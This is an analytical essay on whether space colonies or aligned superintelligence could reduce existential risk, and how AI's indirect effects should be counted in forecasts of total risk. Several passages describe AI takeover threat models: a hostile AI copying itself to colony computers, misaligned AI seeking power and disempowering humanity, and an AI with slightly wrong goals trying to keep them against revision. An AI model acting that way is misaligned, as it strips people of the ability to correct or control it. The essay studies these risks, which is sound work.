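Starship, the rocket SpaceX wants to use to settle Mars, first reached orbit on 28 September 2026, after 13 suborbital tests (Spaceflight Now's *Starship returns to Earth* (2026)). It still has to demonstrate major capabilities before it can fly complete missions to the Moon or Mars, according to *SpaceX's Starship just turned 10 years old* (Jones, 2026). One is refuelling in space, which SpacePolicyOnline's *Musk Embraces the Moon* reports had been delayed repeatedly.

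Musk once planned to send five uncrewed Starships to Mars in 2026 and people in 2028. In February 2026 he announced that SpaceX would first build a "self-growing city" on the Moon, which he said might take less than 10 years, compared with more than 20 for one on Mars (Bloomberg Government's *Musk Shifts Focus to Moon as Mars Mission Remains Years Away* (2026)). He still wanted to start on the Mars city within five to seven years (Dawn's *SpaceX prioritises lunar ‘self-growing city’ over Mars project* (2026)).

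By July, Elon Musk hoped to carry as many as tens of thousands of people to a lunar base within ten years (Folk, 2026, *Elon Musk afirma que SpaceX enviará 'miles' de personas a la Luna*). The next month he described lunar satellite factories staffed largely by robots. Kovac notes in *Elon Musk reveals SpaceX plans to build satellite factories on the moon* that Musk's timelines don't always hold up.

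The US government's plans are smaller. ABC News' *NASA adopting Apollo's urgency to build a moon base* (2026) reports that astronauts will practise docking with two lunar landers in Earth orbit in summer 2027, and that NASA has scheduled its first Moon landing since Apollo for 2028. NASA (2026) describes the planned base as a science and technology outpost near the Moon's south pole. The agency wants a permanent human presence there by 2032, according to ABC News' *NASA says it's 'making a lot of progress' on moon base plans* (2026). These plans would not help humanity survive the loss of Earth, because the base would depend on supplies from Earth.

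### What self-sufficiency requires

A settlement is insurance against the end of civilisation on Earth only if it could survive indefinitely without supplies from Earth. It would have to make its own air, water, food and power, and the machines that produce them. SpaceX's directors will grant Musk a billion shares if the company reaches 15 stock-market targets and establishes a permanent Mars colony of at least a million people (Fortune (2026)).

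The last few imports are the hardest to replace. Suppose each of those million people uses a tonne of manufactured goods a year, and the colony makes 99 percent of them. The remaining 1 percent is 10,000 tonnes a year, or 100 flights carrying 100 tonnes each. If those imports include computer chips, medicines or airlock seals, the colony could die without them. Even the United States can't yet make all the advanced chips it needs.

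AI's largest contribution to space settlement might be to reduce the number of people a colony needs, since a model can store the expertise of thousands of specialists and a robot can do several jobs. But robots need chips, motors and batteries, so a colony that relied on them would have to make more of the products that are hardest to make. A self-growing city would need machines that could build nearly every part of themselves from local rock, which is a much harder task than packing car parts.

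### Space settlement as insurance

Advocates of settling space argue that it would help protect humanity from extinction. Carl Sagan, who popularised the idea that humanity is passing through a time of perils, wrote that "every surviving civilization is obliged to become spacefaring". SpaceX warns in its share prospectus that life on a single planet exposes humanity to existential threats, and says it does not want humans to share the fate of the dinosaurs (Fortune (2026)). The philosopher Joseph Gottlieb argued in 2019 that protection against extinction could justify settling Mars even if settlers spoiled part of the planet for science.

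The argument works well for independent dangers. If natural disasters had a 1-in-10,000 chance of destroying each of two self-sufficient planets in a century, the chance that they would destroy both would be 1 in 100 million. The gain is much smaller when one danger can reach both planets:

*risk of losing both ≈ risk from shared causes + (risk from separate causes)²*

Thorstad's central objection in *High risk, low reward* is that space settlements would do little to reduce the largest risks. He accepts that they could greatly reduce natural risk, but that risk is small to begin with. He doubts that a few Martian colonists would stop a machine able to control all life on Earth, or that terrorists who killed everyone on Earth would fail to get their pathogen to Mars. Ord's estimates support him. A colony that removed all the risk from natural disasters, natural pandemics, nuclear war, climate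 change and other environmental damage would lower existential risk by about 0.3 percentage points, out of a total of 16.7%.

Thorstad is more convincing about AI than about pathogens. A hostile AI could send copies of itself to a colony's computers by radio, with a signal delay of 3 to 22 minutes. A virus would have to spend months on a spacecraft, and most infections would become apparent before arrival. An attacker could choose one that stayed hidden longer or smuggle a sealed sample, but that would take special effort. Ord puts the risk from engineered pandemics at 1 in 30. If a self-sufficient colony halved that risk, it would remove about 1.7 percentage points, over five times as much as all the other dangers in that calculation.

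Other critics think settlement would create new dangers. Daniel Deudney argues in *Dark Skies* (2020) that expansion into space would encourage military rivalry and give people new means of mass destruction, including the ability to steer asteroids. Émile Torres argued in 2018 that distant settlements would diverge culturally and perhaps biologically, and that no common government could keep the peace between them. Each might therefore arm itself or strike first for fear of the others.

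These dangers would grow along with the benefits. A base that needs a supply ship every few months couldn't survive a war with Earth or the loss of Earth. A colony that can survive alone would be useful insurance, but it could also survive a war that destroyed Earth. Rivalry could start sooner, since NASA's administrator already describes a race with China to land astronauts on the Moon. Treaties on weapons and asteroid deflection would be easier to negotiate before there are independent settlements that also have to agree.

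AI is likely to become dangerous before any space colony can survive without Earth's help. Musk himself expects a city on Mars to take more than 20 years, and MacAskill and Moorhouse expect AI to match all human research effort within two decades. If AI later made a self-growing city possible, humanity would already have lived through much of the danger from AI.

For nearly every other danger, a refuge on Earth could provide similar protection sooner and more cheaply. Any habitat that could keep people alive on Mars could do so more easily under a mountain in New Zealand. Even after a nuclear war or an asteroid impact, Earth would still have breathable air, water, soil and salvageable machines, and settlers on Mars would find none of these.

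## Could aligned superintelligence end the other existential risks?

Some researchers expect that an aligned superintelligence would bring the other existential risks close to zero and keep them there. If they are right, most of the dangers described so far are temporary. The argument depends on how capable such a system would be, and at least as much on who controlled it and what other people would let it do.

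### From Sagan to Shulman

Sagan described a time of perils that did not involve AI. He imagined life on many planets discovering science and suddenly gaining the power to destroy itself. In a passage quoted in *High risk, low reward*, some civilisations place limits on what anyone may do and "safely pass through the time of perils", while others perish. Sagan thought survival would take wisdom as well as spaceflight. Ord similarly hopes that humanity will become more patient, prudent and united. Thorstad doubts that such virtues could lower the risk enough. If a country with 5 percent of the world's people began to care equally about everyone, it would have at most 20 times as much reason to prevent a catastrophe.

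In *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Bostrom (2003) found it hard to think of a problem that a superintelligence could not solve or help to solve. He expected it to develop every technology people can now foresee, including weapons that could safely disarm a nuclear power. Such hopes go back to the mathematician I. J. Good, who suggested in 1965 that a machine able to make itself smarter would keep finding further improvements and far surpass human intelligence (Yudkowsky, Salamon and colleagues, *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence*).

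Eliezer Yudkowsky's chapter *Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk* (2008) argues that a friendly AI with molecular nanotechnology could presumably solve any problem that can be solved by moving atoms or thinking creatively. Such problems include most diseases and perhaps asteroids, but it is less clear that they include a government's refusal to give up its weapons.

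The researcher Carl Shulman, replying to Thorstad, gave seven reasons why extinction risk would probably approach zero within a few centuries if civilisation survives. The right-hand column adds what each reason depends on besides intelligence.

| Shulman's reason | What else it needs |
|---|---|
| Wealth and technology protect people from natural disasters | Reserves and equipment, built in advance |
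| Cheap detection, barriers and sterilisation stop pathogens | Installation in most buildings |
| Technology protects neutral countries from nuclear winter | Ways to grow food without much sunlight |
| Local production lets supply chains regrow | Versatile factories in many places |
| Space settlements survive local disasters | Settlements that need nothing from Earth |
| Aligned AI blocks misaligned AI | Enough computing power, and authority to act |
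| Technology keeps good policies stable, for example through AI police that enforce weapons bans | Consent or force, and lasting alignment |

Only the last two reasons depend directly on AI. The others depend on wealth and engineering, which AI could speed up.

### What intelligence alone can't supply

A superintelligence could design a universal vaccine in an afternoon, but factories would still have to make it and people would have to accept it. Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, distinguishes reducing a risk from virtually eliminating it. AI might forecast a super-eruption or reduce its effects without being able to prevent it. The difference matters over long periods. At a constant risk of 1 percent a century, civilisation would last about 10,000 years on average, while at 0.1 percent it would last about 100,000.

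War between great powers may be harder to eliminate than any natural hazard, because the problem is mainly political. A superintelligence could draft a disarmament treaty and detect violations, but a treaty also needs governments that will sign it, inspectors who can enter the sites, and penalties that don't start a war. If a nuclear power refused, the remaining option would be to disarm it by force, as Bostrom thought a superintelligence could. A state that feared this might attack before the system was ready.

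Universal monitoring would address threats from small groups as well as states. McAleese suggests that the world might need it, or much better coordination, if synthetic biology let almost anyone cause an existential catastrophe. AI researcher Ben Goertzel made another early proposal, the "AI Nanny". Wikipedia's *Friendly artificial intelligence* describes it as a mildly superhuman system with surveillance powers that would guard against dangers such as nanotechnology and delay more advanced AI until people knew how to make such AI safe.

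AI could remove one limit on surveillance, the shortage of people to watch the recordings. An AI surveillance system would still need sensors in every laboratory, legal authority in every country and a way to intervene in time. It would also have to be extremely reliable. Suppose 100 groups a century tried to use a weapon that could end civilisation. If the system had an independent 99 percent chance of stopping each group, it would have only a 37 percent chance of stopping them all. To bring the total risk down to 0.1 percent a century, it would need a 99.999 percent chance of stopping each group. Its mistakes would also harm innocent people. If it wrongly accused one person in a million each year, that would be about 8,000 people a year.

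A singleton, a single decision-making authority at the highest level in the world, could order such monitoring everywhere and end wars between states. It might be a world government, a close alliance or an AI system. McAleese thinks the first aligned superintelligence could become a singleton, and that unaligned systems built later would then probably pose little danger.

An AI system would need a decisive lead over its rivals to become a singleton without general consent. In 2003 Bostrom thought the step from human-level AI to superintelligence might take days, in which case even a small lead could be enough. But in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) finds it unclear which developer is ahead and estimates that any lead is a few months. Unless progress becomes extremely fast, several superintelligences seem more likely than one.

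### What a safe future adds to the value of survival

Suppose an aligned superintelligence did end the time of perils. Thorstad's model shows how much that would raise the value of reducing risk now. He begins with a world where the risk stays at *r* per century for ever and each century that humanity survives is worth *v*. The expected value of the future is then

*v × (1 − r) / r*

If *r* is 20 percent, the future is worth only four centuries. Cutting this century's risk by a fraction *f* raises the chance of surviving the century by *f × r*. A world that survives is worth *v / r*, so the gain is *f × v*. Cutting the risk by a tenth is therefore worth a tenth of a century, whether the risk was 20 percent or 0.2 percent. A higher risk makes the cut larger, but it also shortens the future that the cut protects.

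Assuming that later centuries become more valuable helps less than one might expect. The same cut from a 20 percent risk is worth half a century at today's value if value grows in proportion to time, and 4.5 centuries if it grows with the square of time. If value stayed constant, even cutting the risk by a tenth in every future century would be worth only five-ninths of a century.

The result changes if the danger lasts *N* centuries and then falls to a much lower level:

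*gain = f v [1 − (1 − r)^N] + f r (1 − r)^(N−1) V_safe*

The first term is the value gained during the dangerous period, which cannot exceed one century's worth. The second is the extra chance of reaching safety multiplied by *V_safe*, the value of a safe future. If the later risk is 0.1 percent per century, *V_safe* is 999 centuries' worth. The table shows the gain, in centuries' worth of value, from cutting this century's 20 percent risk by a tenth.

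| Later risk per century | N = 1 | N = 2 | N = 5 | N = 10 | N = 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2.0 | 1.6 | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| 0.1% | 20 | 16 | 8.3 | 2.8 | 0.1 |
| 0.01% | 200 | 160 | 82 | 26.9 | 0.1 |

The figures for *N* = 1 follow from the formula, and the rest come from Thorstad's table. (The text of his draft gives 160 centuries where both the table and the formula give 16.) He compares a short time of perils to a weekend in which someone has a 20 percent chance of dying each day. That person should do a lot to survive the weekend. Someone who faces the same daily chance for a whole year will almost certainly die anyway, and might do better to enjoy the time left.

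If superintelligence arrived this century and made later centuries safe, the world would be in the table's most favourable column. Thorstad sets this possibility aside in a footnote because it raises too many conceptual and empirical questions for one paper. He argues against wisdom, economic growth and space settlement as ways out of the time of perils, but leaves open whether AI could be one.

Even a modest chance that the AI version is right greatly raises the expected gain from the same cut. Suppose there is a 10 percent chance that the danger falls from 20 percent to 0.1 percent after one century, and a 90 percent chance that it stays at 20 percent forever. The expected gain is then about two centuries' worth, roughly 20 times what it would be if the danger were certain to stay at 20 percent.

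One objection to Thorstad's model is that it ignores what we would learn from surviving. Suppose we think it equally likely that the risk has always been 20 percent or 0.1 percent a century. After ten centuries of survival, the chance that the risk is 20 percent would fall from 50 percent to about 10 percent. This is a good reason to expect lower risk in the distant future if humanity survives that long. But it doesn't by itself make cutting today's risk more valuable, because in this example, if the risk is low later, it is already low today. The large gains come from worlds that are dangerous now and become safe later, which requires something to lower the risk.

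### The premises of the AI version

Rethink Priorities lists 18 premises that someone might need in order to argue that reducing existential risk is overwhelmingly valuable because aligned AI will end the time of perils.

| Subject | Premises |
|---|---|
| High risk now | AI that plans strategically becomes feasible; people have strong incentives to deploy it; aligned AI is much harder to build than misaligned AI; some misaligned AI seeks power; some of it permanently disempowers humanity; other risks are serious but don't destroy humanity first |
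| Low risk later | Aligned AI can solve the other risks; it eliminates the risk from misaligned AI; it stays aligned indefinitely; no bad actor ever controls it; no unknown danger remains |
| A good future | Aligned AI produces great value; human lives are good; animal lives are not too bad; digital minds matter and their lives are not too bad; humanity meets no aliens |
| Moral theory | The value of lives adds up; future lives count for nearly as much as present ones |

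Companies already sell AI agents that plan and carry out long tasks, so the first two premises look fairly well supported. The third is less certain. Language models interpret vague instructions sensibly, which suggests that alignment may be easier than many people feared. Misaligned systems might also seek power but not gain enough to disempower everyone. In one forecasting tournament, participants thought AI was 10 to 100 times less likely to cause extinction than to cause a lesser catastrophe. But if these premises about misaligned AI are false, aligned AI could still end the other risks, and people would be more likely to succeed in building it. The sixth premise fits Ord's estimates, which give humanity a good chance of avoiding the other catastrophes this century.

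The last seven premises affect how much a safe future would be worth. A long future full of suffering animals or exploited digital minds might be worse than no future. Falling birth rates could keep the future population small. Discounting future lives by even 1 percent a year makes a life in 1,000 years worth about 1/23,000 of a life today. On some moral theories, adding happy people does not make the world better.

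If each premise had an independent 50 percent chance of being true, the chance that all 18 are true would be 0.0004 percent. At 75 percent each, it would be 0.56 percent. Rethink Priorities offers these calculations only as an illustration, because the premises are correlated and some may be unnecessary. Almost any prediction looks unlikely when divided into enough uncertain steps. Only the five premises about risk being low later bear directly on whether aligned AI can end the other risks. The chance that all five are true would be 24 percent at 75 percent each, and 59 percent at 90 percent each.

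### Whose superintelligence?

The people who control an aligned system may intend harm. Rethink Priorities mentions terrorists and people who would use AI to take a larger share of the world's wealth without creating more. In 2003 Bostrom warned that developers might build a superintelligence to serve only themselves. He also argued that the benefits could be so vast that even a tiny share would give everyone a long and very good life. Such abundance would make a fair division of wealth less urgent, but it would give people outside the ruling group no way to protect their share.

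Defenders of the argument can reply that nearly everyone wants to avoid extinction. People who disagree about religion or taxes could still tell an AI to stop engineered pandemics. This reply is stronger for dangers that benefit nobody than for nuclear weapons, which governments keep because they believe the weapons protect them.

If several rival superintelligences were each aligned with a different government, they could help those governments negotiate, and each could stop the others from ruling the world. But they could also design weapons for states that still distrust one another. If each of five rivals had an independent 2 percent chance per century of starting a catastrophic war, the chance that at least one would do so in a given century would be nearly 10 percent. Someone might also later build a misaligned system. Rethink Priorities notes an argument that a dominant aligned AI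 could probably resist such a challenger, but calls the claim speculative. The argument also wouldn't apply to evenly matched rivals, because none of them would be dominant.

### Oppression and permanent mistakes

A singleton could prevent those wars, but nobody outside it could correct its mistakes. If it became a permanent tyranny, that would itself be an existential catastrophe. If a singleton removed an 8 percent risk from other causes but had a 10 percent chance of becoming a permanent tyranny, creating it would raise the total risk.

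An AI singleton could also go wrong without anyone meaning harm. Bostrom described a "false utopia", a world that seems desirable to its planners but has irreversibly lost something essential to human flourishing. He expected a friendly superintelligence to stay friendly, because changing its goals would make it less likely to achieve its current ones. The same reasoning implies that a system with slightly wrong goals would also try to keep them. Lasting alignment is therefore safe only if the original goals were right or people can still revise them.

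One option is to give the system a narrow job, such as looking for a short list of weapons and reporting what it finds to several independent bodies, with no power over anything else. Another, which Bostrom suggested, is to ask a superintelligence to estimate what people would want if they were better informed and had thought for a very long time. A narrow job limits both the harm the system can do and the risks it can remove. Asking for people's considered wishes preserves more of the benefit but requires much more trust, since nobody could easily check the answer.

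### New dangers and the limits of foresight

Superintelligence might also invent dangerous technologies faster than people could control them. According to Nielsen's argument, this could happen even with aligned systems. To prevent it, an aligned system would have to stop everyone else from developing such technologies, which would again require monitoring or a singleton.

We also can't list the dangers that nobody has thought of. No intelligence can calculate a result from measurements that don't exist, and small errors grow quickly in chaotic systems. If the error in a forecast doubles every two days, measurements a thousand times as precise would extend the forecast by only about 20 days. A superintelligence would face these limits when predicting weather, and perhaps wars.

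People can survive some dangers without foreseeing them, though. Food reserves help after a volcanic eruption, an asteroid impact or a nuclear war, and clean air protects against pathogens that nobody has seen. Nobody knows whether the number of dangerous technologies is finite, but if it is, the risk would fall once people had learned to control them all. An aligned superintelligence could therefore plausibly remove most of the risk from pandemics and natural disasters, but ending the risks from human conflict would also take a political settlement.

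### Do the other risks justify haste?

If superintelligence would remove other dangers, each year without it leaves humanity exposed to them. Bostrom argued in 2003 that it should therefore be built "with great care, as soon as possible". If nanotechnology came first, humanity would have to survive the risks of both technologies, whereas an aligned superintelligence built first could help with the risks of nanotechnology. Suppose nanotechnology carries a 5 percent risk and superintelligence 10 percent. Building superintelligence first gives a total risk of 10 percent if it then removes the risk from nanotechnology, while developing nanotechnology first gives 14.5 percent. But if the delay let researchers cut the AI risk to 4 percent, developing nanotechnology first would lower the total to 8.8 percent.

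McAleese tried to estimate this trade-off. He guessed that a superintelligence built in 2022 would have had a 50 percent chance of causing an existential catastrophe, and that each year of alignment research lowers that chance by about one percentage point. State risks such as nuclear war, climate change and asteroids add only about 0.003 points a year, some 300 times less. He concluded that, considering state risks alone, superintelligence could be delayed by 1,000 years without much added danger, although those risks would total about 3 percent over that time.

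Step risks from other new technologies are much larger. McAleese used Ord's figures to put them at about 8 percent this century, and thought that hastening superintelligence might be right if they were growing. Spread evenly over the century, that is 0.08 percentage points a year, about a twelfth of the risk reduction he expected from a year of alignment research. Haste would make sense if alignment research were less than a twelfth as productive as he guessed, or if most of the other danger fell within the next few years. Both are possible, and his figure for alignment is not based on any measurement.

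*A simple model of AGI deployment risk* (Binder, 2021) found that it could easily be rational for humanity to accept an AI risk of a few percent, and that people who cared mainly about their own survival should accept more. Better safety techniques might encourage those people to deploy AGI sooner, so spreading the techniques would not always reduce existential risk.

Bostrom's 2026 paper takes the viewpoint of people now alive. He compares superintelligence to risky surgery for a disease that will otherwise be fatal, since about 170,000 people die every day. Without superintelligence, he assumes, people have an average of 40 years left. With it, they could have the death rate of healthy 20-year-olds and live another 1,400 years or so. Launching immediately then raises life expectancy if

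*(1 − AI risk) × 1,400 > 40*

which holds for any risk of extinction below about 97 percent. If superintelligence extended the average remaining life only to 60 years, the limit would be 33 percent.

Almost none of this urgency comes from the other existential risks. Suppose the AI risk starts at 20 percent and falls by a tenth of its current level each year. Bostrom's formula for the best launch date then gives a delay of about eight months for people who want to maximise their own life expectancy. If the aim is only to avoid existential catastrophe, and the other risks add up to 0.1 percent a year until superintelligence ends them, the best delay is about 29 years. If superintelligence would end only half of those risks, it is about 36 years.

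Bostrom left the analysis of existential risk for future work, which he says in his online introduction to *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* might never get done. In *Full speed ahead*, Haggstrom reads the paper as a case for accelerating AI, a position he finds abhorrent in present circumstances. In a discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom replied that he would not endorse its viewpoint as his overall view.

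The timing of a delay matters as well as its length. Bostrom expects safety research to advance fastest once researchers can study the finished system, so he favours reaching that point quickly and then pausing for months or a few years before full deployment. An early ban might leave people less willing to stop later. It could also push research into military programmes or less cooperative countries, and if computers kept improving during the ban, progress might be explosive when it ended. McAleese adds that cheaper hardware would let more groups build a superintelligence, including some that could not afford a safety team.

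These are good reasons to design a pause carefully, but on Ord's estimates, the other existential risks are too small in any one year to justify skipping a year of useful safety work. The case for moving faster becomes stronger if safety research stalls, or if weapons made with existing AI become so dangerous that waiting is no longer the safer choice.

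## How should AI's indirect effects be counted in total risk?

If someone used an AI system to design a virus that ended civilisation, a list of risks organised by direct cause, like Ord's, would class the disaster as an engineered pandemic. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (Chin, 2025) instead includes weapons made with AI's help among six catastrophic risks of AI, along with environmental damage and geopolitical conflict. Anyone who combines the two lists may count the same disaster twice. It can also be left out entirely if a biologist estimates pandemic risk from past outbreaks while an AI researcher considers only systems that escape human control.

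### Combining separate risks

Existential risks don't quite add up, because humanity can lose its future only once. If the risks are independent, the chances of surviving each one multiply:

*total risk = 1 − (1 − risk A) × (1 − risk B) × (1 − risk C)*

Suppose that in a world without AI, this century's existential risk is 1 percent from nuclear war and 2 percent from pandemics. The total is 1 − 0.99 × 0.98, or 3.0 percent. Now suppose that AI brings a 10 percent risk of takeover and also raises pandemic risk to 3 percent. The total becomes 1 − 0.90 × 0.99 × 0.97, or 13.6 percent, so AI adds 10.6 percentage points. If AI instead lowers pandemic risk to 1.5 percent, the total is 12.2 percent and AI adds 9.3 points. Takeover accounts for most of the total in both cases, but the 1.3-point difference between them exceeds the risk from nuclear war.

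Counting the extra point of pandemic risk under both AI and pandemics would give a total of 14.5 percent, and counting it under neither would give 12.7 percent. The simplest way to avoid both mistakes is to list every risk twice, once for a world with AI and once for a world without it, and subtract one total from the other. The AI-assisted pandemic can then go under either heading, as long as it appears exactly once.

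### When the risks share a cause

Multiplying the survival chances gives the wrong total if the risks are correlated. Two independent risks of 10 percent each make a total of 19 percent. But suppose each risk is 20 percent in a century of great-power rivalry and zero in a peaceful one, and both kinds of century are equally likely. Each risk still averages 10 percent, but the total is 18 percent because the two catastrophes are more likely to occur together than if they were independent. If they always occurred together, the total would be 10 percent.

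AI could connect many risks in this way. Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen mapped causal paths from the AI of 2022 to existential catastrophe, and the table gives the main ones.

| What AI affects | How this could raise existential risk | Risks affected |
|---|---|---|
| Relations between states | Arms races and great-power war | Nuclear war, biological weapons, unaligned AI |
| Ability to cause harm | Malicious design of pathogens | Pandemics |
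| Social media | Disinformation and distrust | Pandemics, climate change |
| Power of technology companies | Lobbying that weakens regulation | Most risks, through worse political decisions |
| State surveillance | Stronger control over citizens | A lasting repressive regime |
| Energy use | Carbon emissions from training AI | Climate change |

Cyberattacks appear on the map only as a cause of tension between states. Natural hazards have no path of their own, though distracted or divided governments might prepare for them less well. Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen tentatively judged AI's effect on relations between states to be especially important because it bears on five of the six sources of risk they considered. They rightly called such comparisons speculative at best, since one strong path can matter more than five weak ones. But the map does give reason to doubt that the risks are independent,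 since a single AI arms race could worsen several of them at once.

### Damage that builds up

Some indirect effects don't belong to any one catastrophe. Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, distinguishes decisive from accumulative risk. A decisive catastrophe is abrupt and enormous, such as a superintelligence seizing control. An accumulative catastrophe occurs when smaller disruptions gradually weaken society until another shock causes an irreversible collapse.

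Kasirzadeh illustrates this with a hypothetical scenario set in 2040. AI-generated propaganda has made rational public debate nearly impossible, networks of hacked household devices attack power grids, and surveillance has eroded trust in government. Automation has also eliminated nearly 40 percent of the jobs that existed before 2025. People might cope with any one of these problems, but each makes the others harder to solve.

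AI can have a large effect on existential risk even if it has no influence on the final shock. If a severe shock has a 20 percent chance of happening this century and would then have a 1 percent chance of causing permanent collapse, the risk is 0.2 percent. If AI weakens society enough to raise the chance that the shock causes collapse to 5 percent, the risk is 1 percent. AI has added 0.8 percentage points, but they would appear under nuclear war or solar storms in a list organised by the final shock.

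The 2040 scenario is a thought experiment, so it gives no reason to prefer 5 percent to 1.1 percent. It also requires damage to outpace repairs for years, but people usually respond to damage they can see, for example by fixing software or changing laws. Kasirzadeh does allow for partial recoveries. The argument is strongest where repairs depend on something AI has damaged, such as public trust.

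### Dividing the blame

When several causes work together, their separate contributions may not add up to the total. Suppose AI is much more useful to an attacker who can buy DNA from companies that don't screen orders. The table gives invented figures for pandemic risk, consistent with the earlier example.

| | All companies screen orders | Some companies don't |
|---|---|---|
| Without AI | 1.7% | 2.0% |
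| With AI | 1.9% | 3.0% |

A cause's counterfactual contribution is how much the risk would fall without that cause, similar to Ord's measure of a risk factor. From a starting risk of 3.0 percent, removing AI would lower the risk by 1.0 percentage point, and universal screening would lower it by 1.1. These add up to 2.1 points, but doing both would lower the risk by only 1.3. The sum is 0.8 points too high because that much of the risk requires both AI and the lack of universal screening, so it is counted in full in each contribution.

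The opposite happens when either cause is enough by itself. If two chatbots can each teach an attacker everything needed, withdrawing only one changes nothing, so each has a counterfactual contribution of zero, although withdrawing both would prevent the attack.

The Shapley value divides the total among the causes without double counting. It averages the amount each cause adds over every order in which the causes could arrive. AI adds 0.2 points if it arrives before unscreened DNA sales and 1.0 if it arrives after them, so its share is 0.6. Unscreened sales add 0.3 points if they come first and 1.1 if they come second, so their share is 0.7. The two shares sum to the total of 1.3 points.

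A government deciding whether to require screening should use the counterfactual figure of 1.1 points, because that is how much the law would reduce risk if AI stayed as it was. Shapley shares are better for dividing credit or costs. If an AI safety group and a DNA-screening group each claim their full counterfactual effect, a donor who funds both might expect 2.1 points of risk reduction but get 1.3. But Shapley shares depend on which causes are included. Adding the attacker as a third cause would reduce AI's share without changing the total risk.

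### What would a world without AI look like?

All these calculations need a baseline. "Without AI" could mean that nobody had ever invented it, that progress stopped with today's systems, or that progress continued slowly. Suppose pandemic risk would be 2 percent if AI had never existed, 2.4 percent if it stopped improving now, and 3 percent if it kept improving fast. Fast-improving AI then adds 1 percentage point of risk compared with a world that never had AI, but stopping progress now would prevent only 0.6 points of that increase.

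A world where AI had never existed is also hard to imagine in detail. It would lack both AI-designed pathogens and the medicines that AI helped discover, and the engineers who would have built AI would have worked on other inventions.

AI may also bring a danger forward instead of creating it, so its apparent effect on total risk can depend on when the forecast ends. Suppose people would have developed a new weapon in 2080 anyway, but AI brings it forward to 2040, and the weapon carries an existential risk of 0.05 percent a year once it exists. A forecast that ends in 2100 will include about 3 percent of risk from the weapon with AI and 1 percent without it. Whether AI has raised the long-run total by those two points depends on what happens after 2100. If people need 60 years to learn to control the weapon whenever it arrives, the total is about 3 percent in both cases, and AI only makes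 the risk come earlier.

### The 2022 tournament

The best-known forecasts of total risk come from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, held from June to October 2022. Its participants were 80 experts and 89 "superforecasters", people with a record of accurate short-term predictions. They made forecasts alone and then in teams, exchanging arguments over four stages. Hadshar explains that because no one can check a forecast for 2100 soon enough to reward it, the organisers rewarded participants for predicting one another's long-range forecasts. They also gave prizes for good explanations.

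The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* reports that the median expert gave a 20 percent chance of a global catastrophe by 2100 and a 6 percent chance of human extinction. The median superforecaster gave 9 percent and 1 percent. A catastrophe meant the death of more than 10 percent of humanity within five years, and extinction included any fall in population below 5,000. The table lists the superforecasters' medians by cause.

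| Cause | Catastrophe by 2100 | Extinction by 2100 |
|---|---|---|
| AI | 2.13% | 0.38% |
| Nuclear weapons | 4% | 0.074% |
| Engineered pathogens | 0.8% | 0.01% |
| Natural pathogens | 1% | 0.0018% |
| Non-human causes such as asteroids | 0.05% | 0.0043% |
| **Any cause** | **9.05%** | **1%** |

The separate extinction risks sum to about 0.47 percent, less than half of the total. The rest is not a reliable estimate of the risk from catastrophes with mixed causes, because the organisers asked about the total separately and collected the pathogen figures in a later survey. Even without those differences, medians for separate causes need not sum to the median total. If three forecasters each see a 1 percent risk from a different cause and no other danger, the median for every cause is zero, but the median total is 1 percent.

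The categories also overlapped, because some participants mentioned biological and nuclear weapons when explaining how AI might kill everyone. The two groups disagreed most about AI. The AI experts' median estimates were 12 percent that AI would cause a catastrophe and 3 percent that it would cause extinction, about six and eight times the superforecasters' figures.

People who gave high estimates for AI also tended to give high estimates for nuclear and biological risks, which suggests they disagreed partly about how fragile civilisation is, not only about AI. The experts may also have been unusually worried to begin with. About 42 percent had attended a meeting of the effective altruism movement, which takes existential risk very seriously, compared with 9 percent of superforecasters. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*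 that four months of discussion did not materially change either side's views.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found that the two groups had been about equally accurate overall on 38 questions whose answers were known by mid-2025, so their later record doesn't show which group to believe. Accuracy about events three years away may also be weak evidence of accuracy about 2100.

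### Forecasts for fast and slow AI

A newer survey comes closer to comparing risk with and without AI. In May and June 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* asked for forecasts under two scenarios. AI in 2030 is only a capable assistant in the slow scenario, but can match or surpass the best people at both mental and physical tasks in the rapid one. The median expert put the chance of an AI-related global catastrophe by 2100 at 2 percent if progress is slow and 10 percent if it is rapid.

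With rapid progress, the median chance of a catastrophe from any cause was 15 percent, which leaves roughly 5 percent for catastrophes unrelated to AI. The institute also calculated AI's share of each person's total risk, and the median share was 67 percent with rapid progress and about 30 percent with slow progress. If the 2 percent risk from AI with slow progress is 30 percent of the total, the total is about 7 percent, which again leaves about 5 percent for other causes. Subtracting and dividing medians is crude, but the experts seem to think that rapid progress would add about 8 percentage points of risk from AI and leave other risks roughly unchanged.

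The forecasters could still expect AI to affect pandemics or nuclear war, because they may have assigned to the AI category any disaster that AI made worse. The institute describes that category as both catastrophes "directly caused by AI" and "AI-related" ones, and an AI-assisted pandemic fits the second description better. Forecasters who gave AI a high share argued that it was becoming so entangled with every danger that a catastrophe without it was hard to imagine. Others saw nuclear war and pandemics as large risks in their own right. The 67 percent therefore partly reflects how people understood the question.

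The slow scenario still includes AI, but it is easier to imagine than a world without AI and closer to a choice that governments might face. The two scenarios may also differ in other ways. For example, rapid progress might be more likely in a world with an intense arms race, and some of the extra risk would then come from the race rather than from AI.

### Separating loss of control from other AI catastrophes

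A few researchers have tried to divide AI risk by mechanism. A 2023 scenario model estimated the risk if people develop artificial general intelligence by 2070. It gave a 5.7 percent chance of an existential catastrophe from loss of control over such a system, and a 6.0 percent chance from other related catastrophes, such as nuclear wars and engineered pandemics worsened by AI. If these estimates are right, about half of AI's existential risk could remain even if every system stayed under human control.

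The calculation began with public forecasts of a 38 percent chance of a global catastrophe by 2100 and a 46 percent chance that any such catastrophe would come from an AI failure. Multiplying these gives about a 17 percent chance of a catastrophe caused by AI. Dividing by the model's 65 percent chance of general intelligence by 2070 raises this to 26 percent in the futures where general intelligence arrives by then, assuming AI could cause a global catastrophe only in those futures. The model then attributed 35 percent of these catastrophes to loss of control. It estimated that about 22 of those 35 percentage points would be unrecoverable, compared with only 23 of the other 65.

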